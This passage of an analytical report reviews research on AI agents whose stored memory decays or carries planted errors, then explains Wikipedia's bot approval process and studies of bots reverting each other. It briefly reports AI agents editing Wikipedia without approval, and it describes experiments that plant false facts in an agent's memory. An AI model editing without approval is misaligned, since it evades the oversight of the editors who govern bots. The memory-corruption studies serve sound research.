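The drop from the best score exaggerates the decline. Each score depends on 50 puzzles and will fluctuate, so the highest of several is partly luck, and a later score will usually be lower. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer, and shows that 400 steps of note-keeping brought no reliable benefit. The evidence that it did harm is weaker.

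The same caution applies to the team's tests of seven published memory systems. Each system fell from its best score in at least one setting. The declines were smaller with the stronger of two models, averaging 2.9 points in WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12.6 with GPT-5.4 mini.

### Four kinds of aging

Lessons about puzzles are harder to write than notes about a person's life, so the results need not carry over. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test for the second case, called AgingBench. An assistant takes part in 50 conversations. In the first eight, the user mentions facts that never change, such as a library membership number. Later conversations add similar facts about other people, as well as user details that do change. The researchers question the assistant at intervals and distinguish four kinds of aging:

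- Compression aging is the loss of facts as the agent writes and rewrites its store. The measure is the share of facts missing from the store after session 50.
- Interference aging is a drop in accuracy on facts that are still in the store, because similar entries crowd them out.
- Revision aging occurs when a fact has changed and the agent answers with an old version.
- Maintenance aging follows from something people do to the system. In the main test, another model takes over the writing of the store after 30 sessions, and the measure is how many more facts disappear than in a run without the change.

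Each design has its own weakness. The table shows the losses, in percentage points, when GPT-6 Luna maintained the store, except in the last column, where GPT-4o mini, a much older model, took over.

| Design | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records with ordinary retrieval | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
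| Latest session plus a short summary | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

The top row limits what can be concluded from the good results for raw records in the puzzle tests, where the agent had every record in its input. When software has to pick a few records from a large store, it may miss the right one, and the agent may answer with a neighbor's membership number or an address that is no longer valid. Answers can therefore get worse over time even though the raw store still holds the correct information.

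In one case, a true entry disappeared without anyone judging it false. In session 4 the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna kept the brand in its summary through session 30, but the line moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then repeatedly exceeded its word limit, the software cut off the end, and the brand was gone by session 35.

GPT-4o mini lost the same fact in its notebook. It first recorded the brand as a store. After session 24 it deleted 86 notes in one update, leaving five. By session 50 it gave the favorite brand of the user's college roommate instead.

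Newer models do much better with the notebook. After 50 sessions, GPT-4o mini answered 19% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Since session 8, Luna had lost only three percentage points and Haiku five. So an agent can rewrite its knowledge base many times without much decay, at least when the knowledge base holds plain facts and has room for them.

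A better model does not fix every design. With the short summary, limited to about 2% of the length of the conversations it replaced, all five models in this comparison scored between 2% and 8%. Switching models at session 30 could help or hurt. GPT-4o mini lost facts from a notebook that GPT-6 Luna had kept well, while GPT-6 Luna preserved 21 points more of GPT-4o mini's notebook than GPT-4o mini did by itself. A company that switches to a cheaper model for routine upkeep could therefore damage a knowledge base that a better model had built.

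### How a deleted rule can return

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains why an agent may relearn a bad lesson after an operator deletes it. Suppose a shopping agent has a rule to buy the first product whose name matches, without checking the size. It follows the rule on ten tasks and succeeds on the six where the size happens to be right. The operator deletes the rule but leaves the records of the ten tasks. When the agent next looks for a pattern in its successes, it finds that it bought the first match every time, and it writes the rule again.

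Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and they split its probability into three factors. Let $q$ be the chance that the records the agent draws on include one made with a bad rule in view. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the agent then writes a bad rule, and $\eta$ the chance that such a rule enters the store. The chance that one round of lesson-writing stores a bad rule in this way is

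$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With $q = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the formula gives 18%. Leaving out the affected records makes $q$ zero, and rejecting every bad rule makes $\eta$ zero. The formula covers only one round, so it does not show whether bad rules accumulate.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, never stores lessons. The agent keeps a record of each task and its outcome. For a new task, it retrieves a few similar records and either uses them as they are or writes guidance from them, which may be a pattern of actions, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these four options based on how well each worked on up to ten similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call and a bonus for rarely tried options. It discards any guidance after the task.

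The researchers tested this with three open-weight models over ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. The table gives the percentage of separate test tasks that each model solved at the end, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | No memory | Raw records | Stored lessons | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
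| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
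| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Stored lessons beat no memory in all nine rows. But raw records beat stored lessons in seven rows, and temporary guidance beat both in all nine. Temporary guidance used about as many model calls per task as raw records, 9.3 against 9.5 on average.

Wang and colleagues also compared storing the agent's guidance for later tasks with discarding it, keeping everything else the same. Discarding it raised Llama's success rate in ALFWorld from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen's only from 92.7% to 96.0%. In WebShop, Llama gained 12 points and Qwen gained 7. This is good evidence that a lesson can help with one task but do harm if kept for later ones, particularly with a weaker model.

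None of this shows that deleted rules return, because kept guidance could do harm simply by not suiting the next task. The researchers' only evidence that deleted rules return is an association. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons that the agent wrote from records made with a flagged lesson in view were flagged more often, by up to 55 points. But hard tasks could make both the old lesson and the new one look harmful. The paper also omits the group sizes, and the researchers did not recheck these totals against the underlying logs. A convincing test would delete a known bad rule and compare what the agent writes from records made with and without it.

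In a small experiment on 30 tasks with simulated phone apps, correct instructions raised Qwen's success rate from 23% to 40%, and incorrect ones lowered it to 20%, a drop of about one task. It is unclear how many of the resulting records would mislead a later round. Anti-Persistence also leaves part of the loop in place, because temporary guidance still affects what the agent does and therefore what its records contain.

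### Following planted errors

Planting an error and rerunning the system gives better evidence of cause. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemDoctor* with an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images. The assistant writes a record for each turn and merges it with an older record if both describe the same thing. The researchers changed a fact in a record to a plausible wrong value, ran the rest of the conversation, and asked about the fact. As a control, they repeated the run with a harmless change, usually reversing the order of the sentences.

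They planted 133 wrong values in this way. At the end of the conversation, 80% were still in the store, and later merges had repaired or lost the rest. The assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the harmless change. It quoted the altered record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers, so a user who asked for a source would usually have been shown that record.

Deleting a fact led to 28% wrong answers, against 3% in the control, but did less harm than falsifying it. A planted wrong value raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supplied the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. Consolidation removes the protection that other copies provide when it merges several records into one.

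However, rewriting caused relatively few of the assistant's ordinary mistakes. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 wrong answers by a smaller model to the step where each error began. Retrieval accounted for 34%, the first writing of a record for 18%, and updates to existing records for 10%. In the rest, the model had adequate evidence but still answered wrongly. These conversations covered a short period compared with the months over which an agent may revise a store, so updates could cause a larger share of errors in longer use.

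When the assistant was not told that an answer was wrong, it saw no problem in two thirds of the cases with planted values. When it checked and repaired its own memory after every question in the full test, it corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. The researchers discarded each repair before the next question, so they did not measure whether repairs help or harm the memory over time. They also planted only one error at a time.

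### Why not keep only raw records?

Raw records did well in most of these comparisons, but an agent cannot rely on them forever because they grow with every task. The AgingBench results show how hard it is to retrieve one fact among many similar ones. Zhang and colleagues still expect agents to need some form of condensing, because a long history is hard to search and its parts are hard to combine. Anti-Persistence only postpones this problem, since its collection of records also keeps growing.

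An agent with condensed lessons sometimes did better than every version with logs, winning by three or four points in two of seven comparisons by Zhang and colleagues in ALFWorld and in AppWorld, the simulated phone apps. The team had summarized each run separately, so the logs were not entirely raw. Keeping one unchanged summary per task therefore seems much safer than letting the agent keep merging lessons. These summaries are also shorter than the full record, though their number still grows with the number of tasks.

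The age of the models limits how well these results generalize. Zhang and colleagues mostly used GPT-5.4 and smaller models of its generation, along with the four in the OpenCode test. Wang and colleagues used three open-weight models, and Jiang and colleagues used only the Qwen3-VL family. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the newest models in the four papers, appear only in AgingBench, where they maintained notebooks of facts very well. None of the four papers tests whether these newer models can repeatedly rewrite problem-solving lessons without making the lessons worse.

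## Who decides which bots may edit Wikipedia, and what do they check?

The agents in these experiments could write to their stores without anyone's permission. On the English Wikipedia, a bot needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, before it edits. The group approves each task separately, so an operator whose bot repairs links has to apply again before the same bot can start on something else.

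### From the first imports to a bot policy

Wikipedia had no bot policy when contributors began using programs to add articles. In February 2002, they imported several hundred entries from an American glossary of telecommunications terms, according to Wikipedia's *History of Wikipedia bots*, after filtering the entries and skipping titles that already existed. Entries imported that August from a century-old Bible dictionary caused more trouble because editors found them biased, outdated and pedantically Victorian. Editors and the bot's creator settled the problems on a mailing list and Wikipedia's discussion pages.

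In the next large import, between 18 and 26 October 2002, a bot called rambot, run by an editor called Ram-Man, created about 30,000 articles on American towns and cities from census tables. An error in the data corrupted around 2,000 of them. In another incident, the bot temporarily made it hard to use Recent Changes, the list where editors review the latest edits. The discussion that followed produced a formal bot policy.

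The Bot Approvals Group dates from 2004, as Dalgali and Crowston note in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*. To join, an editor describes their experience on the group's talk page and advertises the discussion on four other pages. After a week, a bureaucrat (an editor who can grant special rights to accounts) closes the discussion. Members who do nothing related to bots for two years lose their place.

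By May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy had become a long document covering topics from editing speed to article creation. The basic requirement that bots be approved still stood in October 2026. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, found edits that month by unapproved AI agents it linked to OpenAI.

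### How an application works

The operator files a public request stating what the bot does, what programming language it is written in, whether its source code is available, and whether it runs automatically, under supervision or manually. The operator should also give the bot's speed and schedule, and link to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Reviewers refuse vague requests. When DiyarBot's operator asked to make "repetitive automated or semi-automated edits", a reviewer refused and advised the operator to spend some time editing by hand first.

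Anyone can comment on a request. Under the policy, a bot must be harmless and useful, waste no resources, perform only tasks that have consensus, follow the other policies, and explain its edits in informative summaries. Agreement among a few people on a quiet talk page has often led to controversy later, so reviewers frequently ask the operator to notify the editors the task might affect.

If there is enough need for the task, a member of the group will generally ask for a trial, as TheSandDoctor (2019), an administrator, explains in *Using bots to change the landscape of Wikipedia*. The member sets the trial's length, which an editor in a 2008 Wikipedia discussion said was typically 50 or 100 edits (*Bot policy/Archive 23*). The operator must review the trial edits and repair any mistakes, and the group can order a longer trial if problems appear. The group can also skip the trial for simple,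 uncontroversial tasks, or immediately refuse a kind of task that editors commonly reject.

The trial of DannyS712 bot 33 in April 2019 consisted of 52 edits. The operator made the first few manually to perfect the bot's search pattern, previewed the rest, and reported seeing no errors. The group approved the bot. Dalgali and Crowston describe all 52 edits as perfect, but the message they quote is the operator's own report. Previewing the edits also made the trial an easier test than letting the bot run alone.

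After approval, a bureaucrat gives the account a bot flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from Recent Changes by default. This keeps the list readable, but it also means fewer people see what the bot does after its trial.

Approval covers the task in the request and small adjustments to it. A bot that archives one project's old discussions can change how old a discussion must be before the bot archives it. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs a new request before it removes deleted files.

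Complaints about a bot go to its operator first. If the bot is doing serious damage, or the operator does not answer, editors can use the bot's stop button if it has one, or ask an administrator to block the account. Anyone can also ask for a re-examination on the bots' noticeboard, and the group may then revoke the bot's approval or add conditions. Applicants who are refused can appeal on the same noticeboard. The group has no power over operators, so complaints about their conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

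### One request from filing to decision

*The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes the origin of HagermanBot, which added a name and time to unsigned comments on talk pages. An editor called ZeroOne had been doing this by hand and suggested a bot for it in autumn 2006. The suggestion received about a dozen comments, and after two weeks with no more, another bot archived the discussion. Hagerman, who may not have known of the suggestion, finished a program for the same job on 30 November.

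Hagerman filed the request at 07:55 on 1 December. Tawker, who belonged to the group and ran an anti-vandalism bot, asked for a proof of concept and details of how the bot collected its data. Hagerman supplied both. Tawker approved the bot at 23:22 on 2 December, less than 40 hours after the filing. Nobody else had taken part in the discussion. The bot started work 44 minutes later. It signed 790 comments on its first day and made slightly over 5,000 edits over the next five days.

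Hagerman quickly fixed some errors in how the bot recognized signatures, but other editors objected to the bot even when it worked as intended. The approval discussion had not prevented this dispute because nobody in it had raised possible harms. As a result of the dispute, editors created a marker that people could place on a page to keep bots away, and reviewers began asking the operators of many later bots to respect it as a condition. Ram-Man asked for this feature when he approved AzaBot, a message-delivery bot, on 20 December, the day its operator applied. The marker works only if the operator has programmed the bot to look for it.

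Refusals can be even faster. PkbwcgsBot 10 was meant to fix double redirects, which are redirects that lead to other redirects. On 23 December 2018 a reviewer, Xaosflux, pointed out that several more robust bots already did this, and that they left alone very new redirects that people might still be working on. A second reviewer agreed an hour and a half later, and Xaosflux refused the request two hours after that.

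### Duties after approval

Operators should give each bot its own account, with a name that makes clear that it is a bot. The bot may edit only while logged in, and its user page must prominently identify the operator. Bots that edit only their operator's own user pages need no approval, provided they cause no disruption. People who edit at high speed and with little attention can face the same restrictions as bot operators, whether or not they use a program.

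The operator is responsible for repairing any damage the bot causes and must make sure someone answers questions promptly and civilly. The answers must be available on Wikipedia or a related wiki, because an outside site might require a separate account and email could reveal a person's identity.

The speed limit for bots is fairly loose. By convention, a bot should not exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and all but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. At 20 edits a minute, rambot could have created its 30,000 articles in 25 hours. In August 2008 an editor complained of waking up to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, which is about eight a minute and well under the limit. The editor suggested a limit of five a minute for a bot's first 1,000 edits, but another editor replied that short trials avoided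 the problem.

Wikipedia's bot policy recommends, but does not require, a stop button that other editors can use. Many operators provide one, but only an administrator's block works on every bot. Bots with administrator rights can do much more damage, so their operators must be administrators themselves, show the code to reviewers on request, and shut the bot down at the first sign of incorrect behavior.

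Unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar. A word that looks misspelled may be a name or part of a quotation, and operators can rarely foresee every such case. Exceptions are allowed if the operator can show that no false alarms will occur, for instance with a complete list of the changes, or if the community agrees to let the bot run unsupervised anyway. Editors added the second exception in 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Bot policy/Archive 25*, and it covers anti-vandalism bots, whose occasional mistakes the community accepts in return for speed. Bots should not sort people into categories at all.

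Creating pages on a large scale always needs approval, even if a person does part of the work. The policy does not define "large-scale", though nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages. Since 2022, most mass-created articles have also had to cite at least one source that could help show the subject deserves an article. Operators can reduce the risk by creating pages in small batches, or by keeping them in a project's own space until people have reviewed each one, but they still need approval.

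### What distinguishes successful requests?

Dalgali and Crowston collected 100 requests between March and May 2019. For each, they recorded the text and duration of the discussion, the bot's function, whether the bot was automatic, supervised or manual, how many times a month it would run, and how many pages it would affect. They compared approved and refused requests using word counts, a program that groups words into topics, and standard statistical tests.

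The clearest result is that manual bots were much less likely to be approved. In a model that included the other numerical features, their odds of approval were only 0.085 times those of the comparison group, presumably automatic bots. If an automatic bot had a 75% chance of approval, for example, a manual one would have about a 20% chance. People can often do such tasks with AutoWikiBrowser, a tool for semi-automated editing, so a refusal may mean only that the task does not need a bot and may have little to do with safety.

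Approved requests took 21 days on average, compared with 12 for refused ones. Dalgali and Crowston interpret this as the group taking time to choose the most valuable bots. A simpler explanation is that approved bots usually go through a trial, while reviewers can reject a bad proposal quickly. The difference was also barely statistically significant, and discussion time no longer predicted approval once the model included the other features.

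The analysis of topics is weaker still. A topic that the researchers named "approved updates" multiplied the odds of approval by 13 million. An odds ratio that large usually means that a variable separates the outcomes almost perfectly in a small sample, and here the discussions may have included the announcement of the decision.

Dalgali and Crowston found no link between approval and the bot's function, how often it ran, or the number of pages it affected. But 100 requests are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the paper does not report how many of them the group approved. They also found that words about harm were missing from the most common phrases, although harmlessness is one of the policy's main requirements. Reviewers may still have considered harm, because they can discuss a specific error without using any such word.

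Two requests in the study, PkbwcgsBot 13 and PkbwcgsBot 21, came from the same operator, used the same tool, and were meant to fix formatting errors. The group approved the first, which corrected the formatting of ordinal numbers such as "4th", but refused the second, which would have repaired unmatched square brackets, because the right repair depended too much on context. It did approve another operator's automatic bot, WikiCleanerBot 3, for "some simple cases" of the bracket problem. So reviewers consider possible errors, and an operator can sometimes win approval by leaving out the difficult cases.

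### What a trial can miss

A trial is good at finding frequent errors. If a bot gets a fraction $p$ of its edits wrong at random, the chance that a trial of $n$ edits contains no error is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A bot that gets 2% of its edits wrong has a 36% chance of making no errors in a 50-edit trial, and it would then make about 600 bad edits in 30,000. An error-free trial of 50 edits gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%.

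Rambot corrupted roughly one article in 15, so a random sample of 50 would have included at least one of these 97% of the time. But the corruption came from a single error in the data, and the affected towns may have been close together in the tables, so a trial on the first 50 towns could have missed them all. The 97% figure also assumes that someone recognizes every error, but the operator, who wants the bot approved, is mainly responsible for checking.

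A trial also cannot show how a bot will behave after conditions change. In 2008 ClueBot II created about 15,000 short articles on asteroids from a NASA database. Other bots adjusted the articles' tags and links for years, until someone noticed that Wikipedia held "an out of date, broken, copy of the NASA website", a phrase quoted in Wikipedia's history of bots. Editors undid the work in 2012 and moved the contents to a list of minor planets. Checking a sample of the articles in 2008 would not have shown that they would go out of date.

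The policy does not require regular reviews of running bots. Approval lapses only when the bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years. Otherwise, someone has to notice a problem and complain, which is less likely when the flag hides the bot's edits. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, an editor proposed a probation of about a month after the short trial. Every edit during that period would link to the open request, so people who had never heard of the request could respond to the bot's actual work. Such a probation might have brought out the objections to HagermanBot before its final approval, though a month would have been far too short for the asteroid articles. As of May 2024, the policy allowed extended trials but did not require a probation.

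More checking would need more volunteers, and the group already had a backlog in September 2009. The *Technology report* (2009) in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, listed one newly approved task that week and many open requests. In late April 2024, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* still listed AussieBot 1 and DoggoBot 10, both waiting for more than 13 months. Primefac, a member of the group, was the last reviewer to act on both, and also had a bot request of their own on hold for almost a year. The reviewers did not cause all of the delay, since AussieBot 1 was marked as needing a reply from its operator. But when one person handles several old requests, a busy month for that person can delay them all.

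Other language editions have their own procedures, and a bot approved to work across many of them must still meet local requirements. Some local rules are based on the English ones, as the Japanese Wikipedia's bot page was in August 2008. That month, a visitor from the Japanese edition asked whether someone without an account could run a bot, because they could not find a rule against it. The English policy now requires bot operators to register.

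## What do reverted edits show about bots working against each other?

The Bot Approvals Group judges one task at a time, so it can approve two bots that later undo each other's work. These conflicts appear as reverts in the page history. However, most of the reverts between bots in one count were routine upkeep, although news outlets cited that count when they reported that Wikipedia's bots had been fighting each other for years.

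### How researchers find a revert

Researchers can find reverts without reading the pages. They compute a checksum for every version of a page and look for one that occurs twice. A checksum is a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. *Research:Revert*, a guide for people who study Wikipedia, gives an example with three versions: "This is an article", "This is not an article", and "This is an article" again. The first and third have the same checksum, so the third edit reverted the second. Programs commonly look back through only 15 versions.

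Matching checksums works in any language and on millions of pages. But it misses a revert if the editor removes the word "not" and changes another word in the same edit, because the result matches no earlier version. One research team cited in the guide estimated that checksums miss 6% of reverts, while another found 12% more reverts by comparing the texts themselves.

Researchers had some reason to treat reverts as a sign of conflict. Among human editors, pages with many reverts tend to be the ones that Wikipedians themselves label as disputed. A single revert means little, though, since it may only remove vandalism or the editor's own mistake. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012) therefore counts mutual reverts, where each of two editors has undone the other's work at least once. It scores how contested an article is as

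$$M = E \sum \min(N_1, N_2).$$

The sum runs over the pairs of editors who have reverted each other, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of edits the two have made to the article, and $E$ is the number of editors in such pairs. A vandal with 2 edits and a regular editor with 500 add only 2 to the sum, but two regulars with 400 and 500 edits add 400. According to *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), the score uses this weighting because repeated reverts between two experienced editors usually indicate a more serious conflict. The final version of the score also leaves out the most active pair, so it ignores a feud between only two editors.

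Wikipedia also treats repeated reverting as the problem. Its three-revert rule allows reverts but limits how often an editor may make them on the same page.

### Reverts per bot and reverts per edit

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, applied the checksum method to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, roughly its first ten years. They started with 6,627 possible bot accounts and kept 1,549 after checking their user pages.

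On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in those years, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Bots on the German edition averaged 24 reverts of other bots, and those on the Portuguese edition averaged 185. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, whereas those between two people clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and one year. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute this difference in timing to how bots and people work. Bots go through articles in sequence, with a required pause between edits, while people can watch a few pages and react at once.

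Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other. In 46% of the English bot pairs, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of the pairs of people. The researchers concluded that well-intentioned bots may end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their operators had no formal way to coordinate.

But bots make far more edits than people, so they have far more opportunities to revert. The paper's supplement gives reverts per edit, which changes the comparison. The table covers bots reverting bots and people reverting people.

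| Edition | Reverts per bot | Per 1,000 bot edits | Reverts per person | Per 1,000 edits by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 2 | 3.1 | 79 |
| German | 24 | 4 | 2.2 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 2.3 | 66 |

On the English Wikipedia, people reverted each other about 40 times as often per edit as bots did. English bots had the lowest rate per edit of all 13 editions, although their average per bot was the third highest. Portuguese bots reverted each other nearly eight times as often as German bots when measured per bot, but about one and a half times as often when measured per edit.

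Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the higher count does not mean bots fight more than people. The University of Oxford's less careful press release, *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years*, gave the English bots' 105 reverts as three times the human rate, but the averages per editor differ by a factor of about 34, and the rate per edit is lower for bots than for people.

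Reverts between bots were rare relative to the number of edits, but that rate doesn't show whether they were fights. According to the paper, most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. Different editions also had the same articles at the top of their lists, such as those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger. A dispute over what an article should say would more likely stay within one language, as the human disputes did.

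### What the bots were doing

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study and looked at what the edits did. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation. This experience helped them interpret the edit histories but also gave them some stake in Wikipedia's reputation. They published their code and data so that others could check the result.

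Bots reverted each other 924,945 times in seven language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016, according to a study that used a list of 6,522 current and former bot accounts. Of these reverts, 561,936 were in articles. Half of the article reverts came more than 62 days after the edit they undid, and on the English Wikipedia the median was 138 days. About 94% were the only revert between those two bots on that page, and only 1.5% belonged to a series of more than two.

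The finding that nearly half of the English bot pairs had reverted each other seems to conflict with this because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair across all articles together. If one bot undoes another's link on the page about Estonia, and the second later undoes the first's link on the page about Belarus, the two appear to be fighting even though neither has responded to the other.

One pair that the original team had mentioned to journalists, Xqbot and DarknessBot, shows how such reverts arise. Both bots used the same published code to repair double redirects. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, adding spaces around the dash in the title. An old redirect now led to the previous title, which itself redirected to the new one, so Xqbot pointed the old redirect straight at the new title. Later that year another editor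 removed the spaces. DarknessBot then updated the redirect, which restored its exact earlier text and so counted as a revert of Xqbot. DarknessBot did the same on 24 other redirects within minutes, so one editor's title change produced 25 "bot fights".

Geiger and Halfaker could not read every case, so they sorted the reverts by the bots' edit summaries. They read some cases, wrote a search pattern for each kind of work they recognized, applied it to the whole collection, and checked a random sample of the matches. Then they repeated this with cases that no pattern had matched. They ended with more than 60 patterns.

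Redirect repairs and language links made up 95.8% of the article reverts. On the English Wikipedia, redirects accounted for 45% and language links for 49%. The rest included pairs of bots that did two halves of one job, such as one bot adding a notice when an administrator locks a page and another removing it when the lock expires. Outside articles, one page where bots and people report vandals accounted for 54,946 reverts, because some bots add reports and others remove them after an administrator has dealt with them.

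The researchers give two estimates of how many article reverts were real conflicts between bots. The higher estimate is about 3.5%, which they round up to a limit of 4%. It includes the fights they identified, everything they could not classify, and every other edit with "revert" in its summary. The lower estimate is 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%, and counts only those reverts that came within 180 days and belonged to a series between the same two bots on the same page.

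Both estimates assume that redirect and language-link work contains no conflict. About 27,000 reverts of these two kinds also passed the tests for speed and repetition, but the researchers excluded them all. Counting every revert that passed both tests as a fight would raise the share to about 5.5%. The 0.5% is probably somewhat low, because the tests also removed about half of the English reverts that Geiger and Halfaker had already identified as fights. They identified almost no fights in the other six languages, but English is their first language, and they say they could not investigate cases in the others as deeply.

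Their conclusion that most reverts between bots were routine holds despite these doubts. The exact share of real conflicts is less certain and depends on what counts as a conflict.

### Addbot and the move to Wikidata

The largest case in the replication happened after the period the first study covered. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia, which would make it the most aggressive bot in Wikipedia's history if judged by the count alone.

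Until then, every article's text contained its own list of language links. If someone renamed the English article on a town, bots had to correct the link in every other edition, then correct it again if someone changed the name back. Wikidata, a shared database, replaced these lists with one central record per subject, which made the old links redundant.

Adam Shoreland, who ran Addbot, applied on 14 February for permission to remove the links. For each article, the bot would check whether Wikidata had a record, fetch the links stored there, and delete the same links from the article. If nothing else on the page had changed since another bot added a link, deleting it restored the earlier text exactly, which the checksum method counts as a revert. The Bot Approvals Group approved the task within two days. Shoreland also got approval from other language editions and set up a public page listing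 where the bot was running.

In this case, bots could really have worked against each other. In a comment under the February 2013 report *Wikidata team targets English Wikipedia deployment*, Jarry1250 (2013) explained that editors were afraid to remove links because a bot that didn't take Wikidata into account might put them back. Wikipedia's Wikidata interwiki RFC, a request for comment from editors before the change, proposed first contacting the operators of such bots, then using edit filters or blocks against any bot that still restored links. According to an editor in Wikipedia's *Talk:Wikidata/Archive 1*, a vote to lock bots that kept adding old-style links closed after 14 hours with overwhelming support.

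Geiger and Halfaker write that Addbot finished without major objections, which slightly understates the disagreement. The request for comment had also included a proposal that nobody make edits only to remove links, because this would add more than four million edits to the database, but that proposal failed. Afterwards, one editor complained that a few people who follow bot requests had approved deleting a huge amount of data without the wider community's agreement. Others replied that the plans had been public for a long time and that few people seemed to mind. People disagreed about the task, but the bots were not working against each other, and the number 146,614 does not measure either of these things.

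### The fights that were real

Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits, usually by accident. Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link with the article's title given twice, once as the target and once as the text to display. Every month or two, FrescoBot removed the unnecessary second title, and Mathbot restored it at its next daily update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts between them, until someone raised it on a talk page and the operator fixed it. Readers would have seen the same list either way, which may be why the fix took so long.

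In July 2016, a much faster conflict between two bots damaged articles. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT detected the broken references and repaired them, and Cyberbot II broke them again. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on the page about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. After several editors complained, Cyberbot II's operator switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

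Missing information caused another conflict between bots in August 2009. Editors had decided to rename the category "Super NES games", and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to remove an old redirect, so RussBot followed it and moved the articles back. Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot's operator noticed, removed the redirect, and suggested that Cydebot check for such redirects in future.

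Only one of the cases that Geiger and Halfaker describe in detail involved a lasting disagreement between people. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced them, and Mathbot put them back. Its operator thought the links helped editors who worked on mathematics articles. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in articles and keep the fuller lists on the mathematics editors' project pages.

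Wikipedians had already noticed and ended every bot fight that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is encouraging, but Geiger and Halfaker recognized fights partly from the discussions and summaries that people had left, so they were less likely to recognize a fight that nobody had noticed. Their 962 unclassified reverts that passed both tests could include a few such fights.

*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a smaller study that Newcomb and Mangane did as students in 2021, supports the general picture. It examined samples of edits that four busy bots made in the first three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves while updating lists and tables. People often undid AnomieBOT's work in articles, but in 93% of those cases they undid another person's edit at the same time, so the bot's repair disappeared along with the text it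 had repaired. People also reverted 429 edits by RonBot, mostly because it was wrongly labeling articles on American football players as lacking a position. Those reverts did point to a fault in the bot, but it was a malfunction rather than a dispute.

The students counted only reverts made within 24 hours. That limit suits malfunctions that people notice quickly, but it would have missed all of FrescoBot's reverts of Mathbot's edits. *Research:Revert* gives 48 hours as a common limit, because nearly all reverts on the English Wikipedia happen within that time. But the median time for reverts between bots there is 138 days, so a 48-hour limit would exclude most of them.

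### Two stores with the same number of reverts

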